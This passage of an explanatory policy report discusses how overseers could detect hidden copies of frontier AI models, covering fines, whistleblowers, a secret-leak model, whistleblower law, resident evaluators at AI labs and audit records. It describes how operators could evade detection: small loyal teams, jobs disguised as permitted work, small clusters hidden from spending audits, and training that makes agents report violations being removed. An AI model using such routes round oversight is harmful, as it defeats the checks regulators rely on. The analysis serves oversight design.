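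The state fines could not deter a company of this size. The 1,000 chips for a modest hidden cluster would cost $30 million at $30,000 each, three times New York's largest fine in the example. A 10 per cent chance of paying another $10 million would hardly deter a company willing to buy the cluster.

The EU's fine might deter the company from running a copy that only saved staff some trouble with filters. It would not deter the company from running one that gave it a valuable lead in AI research. If that lead were worth 5 per cent of revenue, or $2.5 billion, the gain would exceed the fine even if the copy were certain to be discovered.

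Besides being fined, the company could lose access to the European market. If a fifth of its revenue came from Europe, a year's exclusion would cost it $10 billion, so even a 10 per cent chance of exclusion would mean an expected loss of $1 billion. The threat would be less credible if the Commission hesitated to cut off a service that millions of Europeans use, as it might. Kwon and Casper also mention personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. This could work better than a larger fine, because the penalty would fall on the few people who decide to hide a copy rather than on shareholders.

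Volkswagen's experience suggests that severe penalties aren't enough to deter cheating. The emissions scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion, and an American court sentenced one of its managers to seven years in prison. The company had cheated for years anyway, presumably because the people involved didn't expect to be caught. In the formula, doubling the probability of detection, p, deters as much as doubling the penalty, F. For a copy that never leaves the building, p depends heavily on whether someone inside is willing to talk.

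## Insiders, interviews and resident evaluators

Even the smallest hidden copy needs somebody to release the weights, supply the chips, keep the servers running and use the output. One person might do several of these jobs, but each extra person could tell an overseer about a copy that no instrument has detected.

The number of people who know about a copy depends partly on where it runs. Baker and colleagues list who would know about different violations. If an operator hides work in a declared data centre, these people include the managers who ordered it, the engineers who use it, the staff who run the cluster and anyone who falsifies the records. If the operator builds a secret data centre instead, construction workers, guards, equipment suppliers and the finance, procurement and legal staff may also know. Moving a copy away from the overseer's meters therefore tends to increase the number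 of people who know about it.

Large AI projects involve hundreds of people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. But running a finished model is a much smaller job than building one, and a team of fewer than ten could plausibly run a copy on two servers.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to learn from the people involved. One is a whistleblower programme, which encourages employees to report violations and needs to give them a safe way to do so. Encrypted messages may not be enough if a state can film its engineers or tamper with their computers. Baker and colleagues suggest regular visits to a building that the overseer controls, where every employee stays for the same length of time so that nobody stands out.

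Employees may also know something that contradicts a declaration without realising it. At these visits, the overseer could let them read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work, on a screen hidden from both sides' representatives. An engineer whose team uses 500 chips would notice if the declaration listed 200.

Rewards can encourage insiders to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their tips lead to. It reported awarding $600 million in 2023, which implies fines of at least $2 billion. Rewards may also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after someone has independently confirmed the tip. They also mention asylum for people who could not safely stay in their own country.

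Interviews can reveal violations that employees are trying to hide. An inspector might ask several engineers separately what a cluster does and look for contradictions. Interviews require the operator's cooperation and an agreed list of topics, so that inspectors can't use them to seek trade secrets. Reliable lie detectors would make interviews much more useful, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

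Reluctance to talk is poor evidence of guilt. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, reported that none of the 11 people his team had asked to interview in Baghdad would speak without an Iraqi official present. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons.

National intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages or break into computers without the suspect's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. In September 2009, for example, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. But an agency that wants to protect its source may not be able to show other states its evidence, and states with weak agencies have to rely on the stronger agencies of other states.

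Baker and colleagues consider these methods the most readily available because they don't need new or complex technology. Operators could probably get around checks built into chips or based on sensors until researchers improve them. Insiders can also expose attempts to cheat those checks, since tampering with a chip takes rare skills. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well any of the three methods would work, because an operator might use only a few loyal people and watch them closely.

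### How long a secret lasts

A simple model shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of revealing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If they act independently, the chance that nobody has revealed it after t years is

chance of no leak = exp(−p · N · t)

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated p from three secrets that came out. The lowest rate, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ or about 1 in 244,000 a year, comes from the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The highest, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ or about 1 in 4,100 a year, comes from the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods. The table gives the chance that a secret lasts five years at these rates and at an assumed rate of 1 in 100.

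| People who know | 1 in 244,000 a year | 1 in 4,100 a year | 1 in 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.98% | 98.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 88.5% | 0.7% |
| 5,000 | 90.3% | 0.2% | Practically zero |

Grimes's own formula is slightly different and caps expected leaks at one a year. It gives almost the same results when leaks are rare, but for 5,000 people at the middle rate it gives about 3 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent.

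Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, and commenters in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the mathematics flawed. In a version of the model where the people who know the secret gradually die, the chance that it has come out rises to 38 per cent after 29 years and then falls, which is an error because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes's later restatement, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids this error by adding up the risk over time. The error doesn't affect the table, because the table keeps the number of people constant.

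The estimates of p are a bigger problem. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing the secret, a number deliberately chosen to make leaks look rare. If only 300 had known, the rate would be 100 times higher. But all three secrets Grimes used had come out. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the secrets that stay secret, and omitting them makes leaks look more common than they are. The true rate could therefore be well above or below Grimes's range.

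People also differ in how likely they are to talk. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving it. The people hiding a copy could lower p by choosing colleagues who share their aims or would lose a fortune if the copy were discovered. Hagen adds that professional secret-keepers divide up the work so that no single leak reveals much.

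A leak may also come too late or be ignored. In the FBI case, the chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 before the scandal became public. A copy that can carry out a cyberattack in a week doesn't have to stay secret for years.

The model is therefore more useful for comparing teams than for predicting leaks, and it gives little reason to expect a leak from a small team. For a team of ten to have an even chance of a leak within a year, each member would need about a 7 per cent chance of talking, more than 280 times Grimes's highest rate.

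AI may make teams smaller. If agents took over the work of 90 people in a team of 100, the chance of keeping the secret for five years would rise from under 1 per cent to 61 per cent at the highest rate in the table. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as executives, data centre workers and those who oversee the AI. They also suggest that developers could be required to train AI agents that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but that person would then also know about the violation.

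### What the law protects

Employees who speak out can lose a great deal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Even if California paid informants at the Securities and Exchange Commission's top rate, they would receive only $1.2 million from the $4 million fine in the earlier example.

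California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A purchasing clerk who noticed an order for an undeclared cluster would not qualify.

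The clerk could rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency. But that helps only if the clerk has reason to think the cluster is illegal, which is another reason to make declaring it a legal duty. SB 53's protections may also be short-lived, since Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft federal bill would override state AI laws.

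The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and included contractors. Covering contractors could help expose a hidden copy, because a contractor may install or maintain its servers. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 8 December.

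European protection is broader. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects current and former employees, contractors and suppliers' staff, and an employer who dismisses someone who made a report has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. Lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act covers purely in-house models, but the directive protects people who reasonably believe that their report falls within its scope.

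These laws offer little help to people who do classified work. The EU directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. In the United States, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can report a concern to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but the law doesn't protect them if they give classified information to a newspaper or a foreign inspector. Snowden still faces espionage charges and lives in Russia. An international agreement would therefore have to specify what officials may tell the other side. Baker and colleagues suggest letting them describe a violation in general terms but not hand over models, data or code.

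### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Overseers could also place their own people inside AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on frontier companies to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station in banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) proposes making such evaluators part of federal law, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development.

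Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons for having resident evaluators. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, although some of the worst risks may arise earlier, during internal use. Resident evaluators could also check whether the company's monitoring covers every deployment, which is close to checking whether a shadow copy exists.

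Anthropic was the first to act. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace.

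The companies and evaluators have argued over what the evaluators may publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control because they feared losing trade secrets. Evaluators may need the information a company most wants to protect in order to judge a risk.

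The terms for outside reviews of Anthropic have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic removed nothing. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can still remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, so readers know that they can't check its reasoning.

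Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the laboratories, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced its terms, but the last point still holds. A bank can't make its supervisors leave, and a law like the one Amodei proposes could give evaluators a similar right to stay, especially if somebody other than the company chose them.

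Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet audit companies' safety claims, because the claims are rarely precise enough to prove false. This is a serious objection to certifying that a model is safe. It applies less to hidden copies, since a company can state how many chips it has and what each one is doing, and an evaluator can check both.

A foreign overseer may be refused access altogether. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that in September the White House asked the two companies not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. The companies did not respond to requests for confirmation, but a senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If a close ally has to wait for access to a model that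 is about to go on public sale, a rival state is unlikely to be allowed to station its own staff in the companies' offices.

### Records that could reveal a second copy

An evaluator looking for a shadow copy would need different records from one testing a model's behaviour.

| Record | What an evaluator could find | What could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs for the weights | Who copied the file, when, and to which machine | Copies made before logging began or from a partner's servers |
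| Hardware allocation | Chips assigned to no declared project | Hidden jobs labelled as permitted work, and chips left off the inventory |
| Purchases and rentals | Payments for chips, power or cloud capacity that nobody declared | Anything that another company or a government paid for |

The records are most useful together, because payments can show that the allocation records omit some chips. Baker and colleagues count financial audits among their weaker methods because an operator can forge documents, but forgery is riskier when the accountants might report it.

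Small copies are hard to find by auditing a company's spending. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 chips cost about $17.5 million a year, which an auditor might notice. Sixteen chips cost about $280,000 a year, which a company spending billions on computing could easily record as routine testing.

Anthropic says it can't publicly share some information, such as details of its computing and training, for commercial reasons. An evaluator who found unexplained chips might therefore be able to publish the conclusion but not the numbers behind it.

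Employee-like access is also limited because a company's leaders would hide a shadow copy from most of their employees too. Evaluators would need the right to see records that ordinary staff can't, including those of the executives' own projects. Even then, they couldn't see a stolen copy on a thief's hardware. Evaluators at Anthropic also couldn't see what the Pentagon does with Claude on a classified network, because Anthropic can't see it either.

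Resident evaluators may be most useful as people a worried engineer can approach in private. The companies could easily undermine this by having laboratory employees observe the evaluators as they work, which Reuters reports is one of the measures under discussion. An engineer who wanted to mention a hidden cluster might then have to do it in front of a colleague.
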